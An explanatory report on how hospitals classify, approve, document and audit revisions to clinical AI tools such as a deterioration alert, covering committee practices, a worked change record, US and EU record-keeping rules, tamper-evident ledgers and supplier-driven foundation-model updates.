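The Health Sector Coordinating Council's *Health Industry AI Cyber Governance Framework Implementation Guide* (2026) sets out a procedure for approving revisions. The Council is a coalition of private healthcare organisations that advises the US government on threats to the sector. The guide is voluntary, but it uses "must" for baseline requirements, and hospitals that adopt it are supposed to turn each one into an internal rule.

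Under the guide, a hospital classifies updates by type and risk. Its AI governance committee reviews material updates, which include retraining, changes to the algorithm and significant upgrades to software that the tool depends on. The hospital can delegate approval of routine patches. It should also set criteria for rolling back an update and keep enough of the earlier version to restore it.

Before fully deploying a material update, the hospital retests the tool's performance, fairness, safety and explainability on data that reflect its current patients. It compares the results with those of the version in use and with the supplier's published figures. A material decline in any measure should stop the deployment and lead to a formal review. For riskier tools, the guide suggests a staged release or a period in "shadow mode", in which the new version runs but staff do not act on its outputs.

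The guide's table of responsibilities doesn't fit this procedure. It assigns review of a supplier's update to IT staff, security staff and the tool's business owner, and makes the chief information officer and chief information security officer accountable for the outcome. Clinical leaders are consulted, and the committee is only informed. A hospital that copied the table could put a retrained sepsis model into use without a committee decision. The table also conflicts with the guide's requirement elsewhere that clinicians have real authority over decisions that affect care, "not merely advisory input". A hospital should correct the table before adopting the guide.

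The guide also deals with disagreements between clinical and security staff. An unmitigated security risk that could endanger patients rules a tool out, whatever its clinical benefit. If the risk does not directly threaten patients, the committee can accept it with extra safeguards and a deadline for fixing it. This approach works better for new tools than for updates, because rejecting an insecure update leaves the old version running, and that version may have security problems too.

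### Three hospitals' arrangements

Hospitals' own documents give a better idea of how approval works in practice. Michigan Medicine's *Clinical Intelligence Committee Charter* describes a committee with nine voting departments or units, whose core members come from areas such as nursing, pathology, radiology, ethics, IT and quality. At least six units must attend for a vote, and the decision must be unanimous among the voting members present. For a new request, the committee can have a model run in the background for six months before deciding whether clinicians should use it.

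*S.M.A.R.T. and S.A.F.E* (Williams, Callcut and colleagues, 2023) describes the Analytics Oversight Committee at UC Davis Health in California. The committee includes practising clinicians, biostatisticians and epidemiologists, as well as people from IT, operations and compliance. It first asks whether a proposed model has a clear purpose and the support of those it affects, then examines safety, accuracy, fairness and evidence.

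*From Pilot Trap to Institutional Capacity*, by Tian, Zhao and colleagues, describes a medical AI laboratory at the First Hospital of Hebei Medical University in China. The laboratory's three divisions handle algorithm development, clinical research and putting tools into practice. The hospital built most of the tools itself, including a model that recommends cancer treatments for specialists to discuss.

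| | Michigan Medicine | UC Davis Health | First Hospital of Hebei |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Committee, by unanimous vote | Committee | Laboratory, within the hospital's wider decision structures |
| Possible decisions on a tool | Endorse or defer | Approve, approve subject to a pilot, decline to evaluate, decommission | No fixed list |
| Rule for approving revisions | None in the charter | None in the framework | Role-based authority and update logs, with version documentation still in development |
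| What triggers renewed review | Nothing specified | Nothing specified | Feedback from use, with no fixed trigger |

These are internal rules, and the two American ones mainly concern whether to adopt a tool. Under Michigan's charter, the sponsor of an AI technology should seek endorsement before deploying it. A completely new model might count as a new technology, but the charter does not specify whether a retrained version of an endorsed model would. It also does not mention withdrawing an endorsement, although the hospital's AI committee switched off its sepsis alert in 2020. The hospital may well have other procedures for changes to its IT systems, but the charter leaves unclear which revisions would go back to the committee.

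The Hebei hospital temporarily suspended one of its clinical AI pathways because it was unclear who had authority over model updates. Tian and colleagues, some of whom helped document the project as it happened, conclude that hospitals develop rules for this by running into such problems. That may be how it happened there, but a hospital that has read about the suspension can assign authority over updates in advance.

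Tian and colleagues present Hebei's laboratory as a single accountable body, which makes it easy to know whom to ask. The drawback is that it both develops and oversees algorithms. When a hospital revises its own model, there may be no outside manufacturer to carry out a design review, so someone who did not build the revision should approve it.

### Sorting revisions by who may approve them

Sending every revision to a committee would overwhelm it, while leaving every revision to the tool's owner would remove any independent check. A hospital could reasonably use three levels:

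| Who approves | What kind of revision | Examples for the deterioration alert |
|---|---|---|
| A named owner | One that leaves outputs unchanged on a stored set of cases, or that stays within limits the committee has already approved | A security patch after which every stored case gets the same score; moving the threshold from 60 to 59 when the committee has approved 58 to 62 |
| A clinical reviewer and a technical reviewer, who must agree | One that changes outputs but keeps the same purpose, patients and users, and meets acceptance criteria fixed in advance | Annual retraining; a second make of heart monitor; a new laboratory test kit |
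| The full committee | One that changes the purpose, patients, users or amount of human checking, replaces the model, or makes a significant trade-off between benefits and harms | Moving the threshold from 60 to 50; using the alert on maternity wards; replacing the underlying model |

No law or guidance prescribes this division. It is less strict than the Health Sector Coordinating Council's procedure, which would send all retraining to the committee. A hospital with few AI tools could follow the Council's procedure, but one with dozens would probably need to delegate routine retraining, provided the committee had agreed the acceptance criteria beforehand.

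The size of an edit is a poor guide to the right level of sign-off. Changing the threshold from 60 to 50 alters one number, but in the hypothetical hospital it produced 15 unnecessary pages for each extra patient caught. Whether that is worthwhile depends on staffing and on what the nurse would otherwise be doing. The committee should make that choice, since it affects people who have no say over the software.

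How much scrutiny a change needs also depends on the type of AI tool. CHAI's risk tool includes questions about how vulnerable the patients are, whether an expert reviews each output before anyone acts on it, how hard the output is to monitor, and how much time there is to intervene if it is wrong. On these measures, retraining a model that doses a fast-acting drug should get more scrutiny than retraining one that suggests appointment times.

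The first step, classification, is the weak point of any such system, because the person who classifies a revision may also want it approved quickly. If two people disagree about a revision's level, it should go to the higher one. The committee could also check each quarter whether a few owner-approved revisions were classified correctly.

Small losses in performance can add up across lower-level approvals, as they do in testing. The committee should therefore review the whole tool after a set number of these approvals, or sooner if the total loss since the last full review reaches a fixed limit. Urgent revisions need a separate route because finding even two reviewers may take too long.

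### Questions for the reviewer

UC Davis Health's questions about new models are also useful for revisions. Williams and colleagues ask, for example, whether the developers tested the model on sufficiently similar patients, whether its predicted risks match real ones, and whether the hospital would be using it outside its approved purpose. With the advice on updates from the Health Sector Coordinating Council and the lessons of comparative testing, they suggest the following list for a reviewer at the second or third level:

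1. What exactly is changing, why, and which version will it replace?
2. If the tool is a medical device, does the manufacturer have authorisation for this revision or a documented reason for not needing it? If the tool is not a device, could the revision make it one?
3. Do the purpose, the patients, the users or the amount of human checking change?
4. How did the old and new versions compare on the same cases, and did those cases include recent patients from this hospital?
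5. Which patients did the old version catch that the new one misses, and do they have anything in common?
6. Will the current threshold still produce a workload that staff can handle?
7. Who produced the evidence, and has anyone without a stake in the update checked it?
8. Who will monitor the new version, and what result would make the hospital withdraw it?
9. Can the hospital actually go back to the old version?

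Asking the fifth question would have revealed the monitor's losses among patients with pacemakers. For a simple patch, most of the questions can be answered in a sentence. If the reviewer can't answer the question about monitoring, the hospital has no reliable way to find out whether it made a mistake.

### Four possible decisions

A reviewer can *approve* a revision, in which case the new version goes into use as proposed. The other choices need more explanation.

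*Approve with limits* means the hospital uses the new version only in some places, for some patients or for a trial period. UC Davis Health has made some approvals depend on a successful pilot. If the retrained monitor can run alongside the old version, the hospital might keep patients with pacemakers on the old version until the manufacturer has tested the new one on more of these patients. Each limit should have an end date and a person responsible for enforcing it.

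*Defer* means the reviewers need something specific before they can decide, such as results for a missing subgroup. They should name what they need and set a date to reconsider. The old version stays in use in the meantime, so if its performance is drifting, waiting for perfect evidence about the replacement could do more harm than the replacement would.

*Reject* means that the revision fails a criterion or brings a risk that its benefits do not justify. The reviewers must then decide whether to keep using the old version as before, keep using it with closer monitoring, or switch it off as well. They may be unable to keep it, because some suppliers replace the model for all their customers at once.

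Michigan's charter gives its committee only two options, endorse or defer. That may be enough for a new tool, since a hospital that defers one carries on without it. But when the committee reviews a revision, an old version is already affecting patients, so deferring the revision and rejecting it can lead to different actions.

### Whether reviewers have the time and skill

Michigan's committee meets once a month for an hour and a half, or 18 hours a year, with extra meetings for special topics. Suppose a hospital with the same schedule has 30 AI tools, each revised four times a year. Reviewing all 120 revisions at regular meetings would leave nine minutes for each and no time for new tools. A revision that arrived just after a meeting would wait a month, and a deferral would add at least another month.

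UC Davis Health's committee worked at a more manageable pace. It evaluated 20 models between March 2021 and the publication of its framework in 2023, less than one a month. It approved 14, and the hospital's data science and biostatistics staff examined 11 of those in more depth. The committee could ask for that help because UC Davis is a large academic centre that employs such staff.

Many hospitals have no such team. Nearly two-thirds of US hospitals have fewer than 100 beds, and Palmieri and colleagues expect smaller ones to buy standard products and trust the supplier's assurances. They cite research in which 61% of hospitals using AI had tested their models' accuracy locally and 44% had used their own data to check for bias. These figures cover models in general, and the proportion of hospitals that repeat the tests for each revision is probably lower, since this takes more work and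 the supplier has often already declared the new version an improvement.

According to CHAI's presentation, fewer than 30% of health systems have formal AI governance frameworks, although 72% use or are piloting AI. The presentation gives no source for these figures, and CHAI promotes such frameworks, so the numbers are best read as rough estimates. It also lists obstacles for community health centres, including limited IT, stretched compliance teams, high staff turnover and little power to negotiate with suppliers.

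The Health Sector Coordinating Council's guide adjusts its advice to hospital size. Hospitals with fewer than 200 beds can give the work to an existing quality or compliance committee, with one person coordinating part-time. Those with 200 to 500 beds should have a subcommittee, and larger ones a dedicated committee. A small hospital might need a formal committee if it has, for example, five or more AI systems or any high-risk one. The guide counts sepsis prediction as high-risk, so by that example a 50-bed hospital with a single sepsis alert might need a formal committee, even if it has no statistician to serve on it.

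### The case that sign-off becomes a formality

A reviewer with nine minutes and a summary written by the supplier may have little choice but to approve the update. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, warn that badly designed oversight can create an "illusion of human control", in which people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the means to do it. They argue that an overseer needs enough understanding to recognise when to act and enough control to act effectively. A hospital reviewer might lack understanding because the supplier will not share case-level results, and lack control because the supplier will install the update anyway. The signature could then shift the blame to the hospital without making patients safer.

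Another concern is that committees seem likely to defer to a supplier's polished validation report, especially if no member could have produced it. Research on automation bias mostly concerns people checking individual outputs, and there is little direct evidence about committees. Gaube and colleagues offer a framework from a research seminar. They did not test whether oversight reduces harm, and they list the conditions for effective oversight as an open question.

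The best evidence that committee review can work is that committees do sometimes say no. UC Davis Health's committee decommissioned one model because of doubts about the fairness of its inputs and refused to evaluate another that lacked support from the people it would affect. Michigan's committee stopped a sepsis alert that had become unreliable. Divakaran (2026), in *Clinically Aligned AI Governance*, adds that institutions with formal multidisciplinary committees reported clearer accountability, earlier detection of risks and safer adoption. This is a secondhand summary of self-reports, and hospitals that set up committees may have been more careful to begin with. None of these examples involves a committee comparing two versions of a model, so they show that review can work, but not that it usually works for revisions.

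Fixing the acceptance criteria in advance would help with time and deference. If the committee has already decided that sensitivity may fall by no more than 3 points, the reviewers don't have to argue about whether a 4-point fall is tolerable while a supplier waits for an answer. They can use their few minutes on questions the criteria cannot settle, such as the effect on nurses' work.

Hospitals could also share the work of evaluating AI. Palmieri and colleagues question whether thousands of hospitals should each evaluate the same products. They point out that hospitals rely on state licensing agencies instead of each assessing every physician's competence from scratch. No such agency exists for AI. CHAI proposed a network of private laboratories to assess algorithms, which the Biden administration broadly supported. The Trump administration opposes the idea, and critics fear that an industry-heavy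 coalition could entrench the largest suppliers and act as an unofficial regulator.

Shared assessment would answer some of the reviewer's questions better than others. A laboratory could compare two versions on a large and varied set of patients, which would greatly help a 50-bed hospital that might take years to collect enough cases. The laboratory could not tell that hospital whether its own threshold still works or whether one night nurse can answer the extra pages. It would also have to assess each new version promptly, or hospitals would rely on a report about a model they no longer use.

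A hospital can check whether its own sign-off has become a formality by looking at how often reviewers ask for more evidence, impose limits or refuse approval. If a committee has approved 100 revisions in a row without a question, its suppliers may be excellent, or its members may have stopped reading the submissions. The hospital could test this by giving reviewers a made-up revision, such as one that passes overall but fails badly for patients with pacemakers, and seeing whether anyone asks for the subgroup results.

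## What the record of a revision must contain and who can read it

A signature shows that someone approved a revision. If a patient comes to harm months later, the hospital also needs to know what evidence the approver had and whether that version was running at the time. A change record shows what changed and why, the evidence for the change, and who approved it and when. A runtime log automatically records what the tool did in use, including which version produced each output. Linking the two creates an audit trail, from which an outsider can reconstruct what happened and who decided it. The law requires medical device manufacturers to keep something close to a change record, but hospitals generally have no such duty, even though they decide when to install many revisions and where to set the threshold.

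### Joining the two records

A change record might show that a hospital's committee approved version 4.0 of the deterioration alert because it caught more patients, but it would not identify the patients that version later scored. A runtime log would cover those patients. It might show that one scored 51 at 02:15 and that no page went out, but not why 51 was considered too low for a page.

A version identifier that appears in both records links them. The product's version number is rarely enough, because it usually covers only what the manufacturer changed. When the invented hospital lowered its threshold, the model's version number stayed the same. A safer identifier covers the whole configuration: the model, the thresholds, any prompt, and the source and format of each input. The hospital can list these items and give the list a new number whenever any of them changes. Clalit's new laboratory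 test kit would have appeared on such a list, but not in the model's version number. For a tool built on a foundation model, the list needs that model's dated release as well as its name.

### US rules on records

ISO 13485, which binds manufacturers through the FDA's quality rule, requires them to keep records of design changes, the review of those changes and any necessary actions. FDA's *Medical Devices; Quality System Regulation Amendments* (2024) explains that where the standard requires approval, the document must carry a date and a signature, which can be electronic. The agency had proposed requiring a signature from everyone who approved or re-approved a record, but dropped the idea after manufacturers objected that it seemed to cover every record they kept. The agency also recommends quantitative evidence where practical, in proportion to the risk, so "performance acceptable" would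 be a weak entry for a retrained sepsis model.

The manufacturer must keep these records for the device's lifetime, as the manufacturer defines it, and for at least two years after release, according to Qualio's *ISO 13485 compliance checklist*. The earlier US rule had the same two-year minimum. A manufacturer that retrains every year and assigns each version a short lifetime might therefore discard its evidence while patients could still bring claims.

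The regulation also helps connect a complaint to a software version. eCFR's *Quality Management System Regulation* (2024) requires the manufacturer to record the unique device identifier for each device or batch, and a batch of software can contain only one version. If the manufacturer must investigate or report a complaint, the complaint record must include any such identifier, the details of the complaint and any correction. These records should let an investigator identify the right model, but they do not capture a threshold that the hospital chose.

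Another binding rule, 21 CFR Part 11, applies when a company electronically keeps a record required by another FDA rule. For clinical AI, it applies mainly to the manufacturer. It requires a secure, time-stamped audit trail of who created, changed or deleted each record, and later edits must not hide earlier entries. A signed record must show the signer's name, the time and the meaning of the signature, such as review or approval. In 2003 guidance, the FDA said it would use discretion in enforcing the audit-trail requirement, but manufacturers must still keep the underlying records. Part 11 does not generally cover the minutes of a hospital's oversight committee, because no FDA rule requires the committee to keep them.

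The security rule under HIPAA, the US health-privacy law, requires hospitals and the contractors that handle their patient data to record and examine activity in systems containing electronic patient information. These audit controls help a hospital find out, for example, who opened a patient's file, but a hospital can comply without logging which version of a model scored the patient. HIPAA sets a six-year retention period for the documentation the security rule requires, but does not clearly apply that period to raw logs.

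### EU rules on logs and documents

From August 2028, medical AI that the AI Act classes as high-risk must be technically able to record events automatically over its lifetime, under the text in the European Commission's *Article 12*. The Act does not define that lifetime in years. Flux Point Studios, a software vendor, interprets it as lasting until the system goes out of service, even if a contract ends or a database moves first.

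Mishcon de Reya's *Article 12 Record-Keeping* reproduces the log's purposes, which include identifying situations that could create a risk or lead to a substantial modification, and supporting monitoring after sale. The Act does not list the fields that a medical tool's log must contain, so it does not explicitly require a version identifier, but a manufacturer would struggle to serve those purposes without one.

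The provider must keep the logs it controls for a period suited to the system's purpose, and at least six months, as Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs* sets out. Article 26(6) sets the same minimum for the hospital as deployer, and appliedAI Institute's *Record keeping* notes that other laws may require longer. Article 18 requires the provider to keep documents available to national authorities for ten years after the system goes on the market. These include the technical documentation and documents on any changes that a notified body approved. The technical documentation must describe relevant changes over the system's life and include dated, signed test reports. Device law already requires manufacturers to keep technical documentation for ten years after they sell the last device, or 15 years for implants.

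The two retention periods are poorly matched. In France, a patient generally has ten years after an injury stabilises to bring a claim against a hospital. By the time of a claim, the manufacturer might still have the file explaining why it released a version, while the hospital in Lyon might have deleted the log showing whether that version scored the patient. Privacy is the better reason for deleting the log early, since it contains health data about every patient on the wards. Storage is a poor reason, because a year of logs would come to about 21 gigabytes if the alert scored 300 patients every 15 minutes and each entry took up two kilobytes.

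All the duties in this table are binding law, although those under the AI Act do not yet apply to medical devices:

| Rule | Falls on | What it covers | Minimum retention | Does it require a record of the decision to revise? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US device quality rule | Manufacturer | Design changes, their review and complaints | Device's lifetime, and at least two years from release | Yes |
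| 21 CFR Part 11 | Mainly the manufacturer | Edits and signatures on electronic records that FDA rules require | As long as the underlying record | Only if another rule does |
| HIPAA security rule | Hospital and its contractors | Activity in systems with patient data | Six years for required documentation; unclear for raw logs | No |
| EU Medical Device Regulation | Manufacturer | Technical documentation | Ten years after the last sale, or 15 for implants | Yes, for changes to the device |
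| AI Act, Articles 12 and 19 | Manufacturer (provider) | Automatic logs | Six months | No |
| AI Act, Article 18 | Manufacturer (provider) | Technical and quality documentation, including changes | Ten years | Yes, for changes to the system |
| AI Act, Article 26 | Hospital (deployer) | Automatic logs under its control | Six months | No |

A hospital could therefore comply with every rule here that applies to it and still have no record of why it accepted a new model or changed a threshold. If US law does not count the software as a device, the supplier has no duty under the device rules either, so there may be no record of the change at all.

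Pending EU legislation could reduce or expand what must be recorded. Simmons & Simmons describe a Commission proposal to move medical devices within the AI Act's annex, which would by default end the duty to keep automatic logs. Parliament's health committee wants documentation rules for healthcare institutions, which might finally cover the hospital's decision.

### A completed change record

Suppose the invented hospital is in the United States and receives a retrained version of its deterioration alert. The new model tends to give lower scores, so the hospital tests it with a threshold of 54 instead of 60. Its change record might look like this, with names and signatures beside the roles:

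| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Record | CR-2026-031 |
| Versions | From configuration 17 (model 3.2, threshold 60) to configuration 18 (model 4.0, threshold 54, or 48 for dialysis patients) |
| Reason | Manufacturer's annual retraining; model 3.2 increasingly overstates high risks |
| Regulatory basis | Manufacturer cites its PCCP, version 2, which lists annual retraining; FDA authorisation letter on file |
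| Data | Stored admissions from 5 January to 5 July 2026, with 780 deteriorations; manufacturer confirms that it did not train on them |
| Acceptance criteria, fixed 3 August | Lower 95% limit for the change in sensitivity above −3 points; at most 110 pages a week; full committee decides if any group with 50 or more events loses over 10 points |
| Overall results | Old configuration caught 520 (66.7%); model 4.0 at threshold 54 caught 546 (70.0%), gaining 61 and losing 35. Change of +3.3 points, lower limit +0.9. Pages fell from 100 to 99 a week |
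| Dialysis patients | Old configuration caught 41 of 60; model 4.0 caught 33 at threshold 54 and 42 at threshold 48, which adds three pages a week |
| Decision | Approve with limits, 14 September: page for dialysis patients at 48 |
| Dissent | Lead renal nurse voted against: 60 events are too few to choose a threshold; keep these patients on model 3.2. Committee's reply: the product cannot run two models at once |
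| Approvers | Chief medical officer, chief nurse, biostatistician, head of clinical IT |
| Installation | 22 September, 06:00, by clinical IT; test page received on every ward |
| Monitoring | Quality manager checks pages and missed patients weekly; lead renal nurse reviews dialysis patients monthly |
| Rollback point | Configuration 17, restored successfully in a trial on 21 September; return to it if sensitivity falls below 60% over four weeks |

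No law or guidance prescribes this format. The date on the acceptance criteria shows that the hospital set them before seeing the results. Because of the subgroup result, the two reviewers who could otherwise have approved the change as a routine retraining could not do so.

The dissent is worth recording even though the committee overruled it, because the nurse identified a specific group of patients and a specific weakness in the evidence. Later reviewers can use that information to decide where to look first, and they would not find it in minutes that recorded only a majority vote.

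### Tracing one missing page

On 9 October, a dialysis patient goes to intensive care at 07:40 after a night in which the alert never paged the nurse. The family asks why. An investigator could work through the records as follows:

1. The runtime log shows that the patient's score peaked at 51 at 02:15, under configuration 18. The alert compared it with a threshold of 54 and sent no page.
2. The configuration number leads to CR-2026-031, which sets a threshold of 48 for dialysis patients. A score of 51 should have triggered a page.
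3. The installation entry says that clinical IT sent a test page to every ward. It does not mention a test with a dialysis patient.
4. The settings history confirms that nobody entered the second threshold. A search of the log finds six other occasions since 22 September on which a dialysis patient should have triggered a page and did not.
5. The investigator runs the stored inputs through model 3.2, which gives a score of 62. The old configuration would have paged the nurse.

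The runtime log alone would have shown the investigator a score below the threshold, and they might have concluded that the alert had worked as intended. If they had seen only the change record, they would have assumed that the lower threshold had protected this patient.

The trace also shows a weakness in the identifier. The log entries listed "configuration 18" although the system's settings differed from those the committee had approved under that name. The investigator could discover this only because each entry also included the threshold applied. The hospital would do better to have software generate the identifier from the settings in use.

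The fifth step supports the nurse's objection, but one patient's case is not enough to show that the committee was wrong to approve the update, which caught 26 more patients than the old version in testing. The clearest failure was in the installation of the update.

If the missing page may have contributed to a serious injury, FDA's device-reporting rules also require the hospital to report the event to the manufacturer within ten working days and to keep a file on it for two years. These rules apply after the harm, so they do not require the hospital to have recorded its original decision.

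### Who can read the records

The oversight committee can read all of the hospital's own records, but only the parts of the manufacturer's file that the contract allows. A manufacturer may have a legitimate claim to secrecy over its training methods or the model itself. It has a weaker claim to secrecy over results from the hospital's own patients, and the hospital can produce those results itself if the contract lets it run the old and revised versions on stored records. The hospital can ask for the right to inspect the manufacturer's other documents under a confidentiality agreement.

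A hospital board rarely needs to see individual change records. It could reasonably expect a summary of approvals, overruled objections, rollbacks and harm, with the full record available in serious cases.

The FDA has much wider access to manufacturers' files. Its investigators can examine quality management system records, and a manufacturer that stores them elsewhere must produce them within one or two working days. Until February 2026, internal audits, supplier audits and management reviews were exempt from inspection. FDA's *Quality Management System Regulation* (2026) confirms that investigators can now read them, including those from before the rule took effect. A supplier audit could be informative if the clinical product depends on another company's foundation model.

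Manufacturers had argued that the exemption kept these reports candid and complete. The FDA replied that regulators elsewhere could already see them. This reply addresses the complaint about extra work better than the one about candour, because an auditor who expects an inspector to read a report may still write it more cautiously.

The public has less access to these records. Federal law protects trade secrets and confidential commercial information from freedom-of-information requests. A manufacturer can mark records as confidential to help the FDA decide what it may disclose, but marking a record does not guarantee that the FDA will withhold it.

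Clinicians usually see only the output and the product's labelling. At a minimum, the nurses on the renal ward needed to know that the model had changed, that it performed worse for dialysis patients at the ordinary threshold, and that a score of 48 should trigger a page. A nurse who knew this might have noticed the error in the first week.

Under HIPAA, patients can ask for their medical records and for other records that the hospital uses to make decisions about them. A score that led a nurse to act probably qualifies, but it is less clear whether a score of 51 that nobody saw does. The change record describes a tool and hundreds of other patients, so a patient probably has no right to it under HIPAA, though a court might order the hospital to disclose it in a lawsuit. EU data protection law also gives patients a right to their own data. The AI Act's right to an explanation applies to one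 list of uses, and medical devices are on another, so it will not help most patients in disputes about diagnostic AI.

Other patients' privacy also limits access. A change record can usually give counts instead of names, but staff might still recognise patients in a small group, such as 12 dialysis patients whom the old version caught and the new one missed. The hospital should therefore keep the list of cases separately and restrict access to it.

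The US Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005 generally makes a hospital's analysis of an incident privileged in court if the hospital prepared it for reporting to a patient safety organisation. The aim is to let staff discuss mistakes openly. The privilege does not cover original medical records or information that the hospital keeps separately from its safety-reporting system. State peer-review laws differ in what else they protect.

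A hospital would be wise to keep change records and runtime logs as ordinary operating records from the start, and to put only its later analysis of the incident in the protected file. If everything went into that file, as lawyers might prefer, the family, and perhaps the manufacturer, could lose access to the facts. But a committee member may hesitate to write an objection in an ordinary record, because a claimant's lawyer could later quote it.

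### Making alterations detectable

*ClinGuard* (2026) describes a system that would make it possible to detect changes to a record after a serious incident, such as removing a nurse's objection or adding a test that never took place. Wu, Nagori and colleagues designed it at Duke University for AI that coordinates care, for example by arranging a patient's move to a nursing facility. A language model proposes an action, and separate software checks it against fixed rules. The system then records the evidence, the rules applied and their versions, the exact build of the checking software, the verdict and any human confirmation.

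The protection relies on hashes. A hash is a short code that a computer calculates from a file, and changing even one character of the file produces a different code. Each entry in ClinGuard's ledger contains the hash of the entry before it. If the hospital kept its change records this way and someone edited record 31, that record's hash would no longer match the copy in record 32. To hide the edit, they would have to recalculate every later record. ClinGuard also signs each entry with a digital key.

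Someone with enough control over the system could still delete the most recent entries, or replace both the ledger and the software that checks it. The design therefore calls for the hospital to periodically send the latest hash to an outside witness, use storage that cannot be overwritten, and give its oversight staff a separate read-only copy. The ledger is not a blockchain. Wu and colleagues argue that within one institution, having many computers agree on each entry would add cost without making the record more trustworthy.

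In a bench test with 1 to 32 simultaneous users, they measured how much time the governance steps added. A typical transaction took 23.6 to 27.6 seconds, nearly all of it spent waiting for the language model. The governance steps, including the ledger, took a combined median of 78.5 to 111.4 milliseconds, depending on the number of users, or less than 1% of the total. Adding an entry took no longer with 100,000 entries in the ledger than with 100, and checking the whole chain of 100,000 took about two-thirds of a second.

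The percentage is small partly because the language model is slow. A conventional deterioration model might produce a score in 50 milliseconds, so an extra 100 milliseconds would triple the computing time, though a nurse waiting for a page would not notice the delay.

The researchers ran the test on one workstation with synthetic and past patient data. No transaction reached approval, in part because the data lacked required forms, so the timings come from proposals that the system sent back or blocked. The researchers also introduced deliberate faults, such as invented policy numbers and out-of-date patient information, and the system caught 91.1% of them in the synthetic data and 87.4% in the patient data. They had derived these faults from the system's checks, so it might catch a smaller share of errors that arise naturally. The researchers plan a trial at Duke, which has applied for a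 patent on the design. The application names three of the five authors as inventors.

ClinGuard also does not authorise any action if it cannot write to the ledger. That is reasonable for a referral, which can usually wait. For a deterioration alert, the system should send the page anyway and store the log entry until the ledger is available again.

A hash chain cannot prove that an entry was true when someone wrote it. If clinical IT had falsely recorded that it set both thresholds, the ledger would have preserved that entry unchanged.

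### How ready hospitals are

Evidence on whether hospitals can produce an audit trail is limited. The most widely repeated figure comes from Black Book Research's *U.S. Hospitals Underfund AI Governance as Adoption Accelerates* (2025), which surveyed 182 US hospital leaders in October and November 2025. Only 22% had high confidence that they could give regulators or payers a complete, auditable explanation of their AI within 30 days, while 44% had low confidence. Pennic (2025) reports that high confidence meant 4 or 5 out of 5, and low confidence meant 1 or 2.

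| Type of organisation | Respondents | High confidence | Low confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| One or two hospitals | 74 | 15% | 54% |
| Three to nine hospitals | 71 | 21% | 43% |
| Ten or more hospitals, or an academic centre | 37 | 34% | 28% |

Advisory Board's *More hospitals are adopting AI. But do they have a governance strategy?* (2025) measures this by the share of leaders who said they could produce an audit trail. The survey measured their confidence and didn't ask hospitals to produce one, so the share that could actually do so may be higher or lower.

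The survey also calls for caution because Black Book sells market research and used the announcement to promote a guide to AI governance. It does not explain how it chose the respondents. Even if the 182 respondents were a random sample, the margin of error would be about 6 points for the 22% figure and about 15 points for the largest organisations. That group had 37 respondents, but its percentages don't correspond to whole numbers of people, so some may have skipped the question, or Black Book may have weighted the answers. The general finding that many hospitals doubt their records is plausible, but the exact percentages deserve little weight.

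The reasons leaders gave are more useful. Limited documentation from suppliers was the top barrier for 41% of them, and 33% blamed unclear ownership among IT, quality and compliance staff. Only 29% had policies in force on model inventories, model history and sign-off, while 48% were still drafting them. Black Book recommends contractual audit rights and a 30-day practice audit, which would at least give leaders a result instead of an estimate of their confidence.

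ASTP/ONC's *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024*, a much larger federal analysis, found that the share of US hospitals using predictive AI rose from 66% in 2023 to 71% in 2024. In Black Book's survey, 37% of leaders reported incomplete tracking of data inputs and model versions. A hospital with such incomplete records might find the dialysis patient's score of 51, but it would have trouble proving which model produced it.

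## Revisions made by suppliers without the hospital's decision

The missed page in the dialysis example was traceable because a committee had approved the new version and recorded its settings. Many products change without such approval. A supplier that runs software on its own servers can replace the model for every customer overnight, and the hospital may learn of it from a release note or not at all. US law doesn't generally give a hospital the right to refuse such a revision, so the hospital needs to secure that right in its contract.

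### Three ways around the committee

The simplest case is hosted software. Suppose the deterioration alert runs on the manufacturer's servers, which receive vital signs from the hospital and send back scores. When the manufacturer installs a retrained model, its own quality procedures can stop the release, but the hospital's IT staff learn of the change only if someone sends a notice and someone reads it. They can't keep the old version because it was never on their computers, so their only option is to disconnect the alert.

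Suppliers can also add AI to a product the hospital already owns. A routine upgrade to the health record system might include a button that summarises a patient's chart. The hospital bought the system years ago, so there is no new purchase for the committee to review. The analysts who install the upgrade may know about the button from the release notes and can keep it off if the supplier provides a switch. As a simple remedy, they could send the committee a list of the AI features in every upgrade before installing it.

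The hardest revision to notice is a new foundation model beneath a clinical product. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Governing Supply Chains for AI Systems* (2026), which is about companies in general, points out that a product can behave differently after a model update even if the company selling it has released no new code. Suppose a hospital uses a tool that drafts discharge summaries, and the tool's supplier rents its model from another company:

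| Step | Who knows | Who could stop it |
|---|---|---|
| The model company releases a new version | The model company, and customers who read its notices | The tool's supplier, if it has asked for a specific dated version instead of the newest one |
| The model company sets a date for retiring the old version | The model company and its customers | Only the model company |
| The tool's supplier tests the new model and rewrites its prompts | The tool's supplier | The tool's supplier, by choosing another model |
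| The tool's supplier moves hospitals to the new model | The tool's supplier, and hospitals that it notifies | A hospital whose contract allows delay, or one that stops using the tool |
| A doctor reads a summary written by the new model | Possibly nobody in the hospital | The doctor, one summary at a time |

If the tool's supplier has asked for whichever version of the foundation model is newest, each new release goes straight into the hospital's tool, and even the supplier may not realise that anything has changed. Asking for a dated version is safer but may not keep everything the same. Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) notes that the foundation model can also affect content policies and what a product refuses to do. For example, a stricter content filter might make the tool refuse to summarise an admission for self-harm.

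When something goes wrong, no single organisation has the whole record. In the discharge example, three organisations hold parts of it, and the hospital has the smallest part. CLS Blue Sky Blog argues that ordinary supplier reviews are inadequate here because they assume the buyer controls when releases happen and can reproduce failures.

Device law partly covers supplier changes if the tool is a medical device. ISO 13485, which binds US manufacturers, requires them to have a written agreement, where applicable, that a supplier will notify them before making changes that could stop a purchased component from meeting its specification. A manufacturer that learns of a change must also work out whether it affects the device. These duties don't require the manufacturer to tell the hospital. If the tool is outside device regulation, the company that supplies it to the hospital has neither duty.

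### The FDA's discussion paper

On 18 August 2026 the FDA published *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a paper that deals directly with revisions to foundation models. The paper is neither draft nor final guidance, and it places no duty on manufacturers or hospitals. The agency states that the paper proposes no change in policy and does not address whether the FDA has the legal authority for the approaches discussed.

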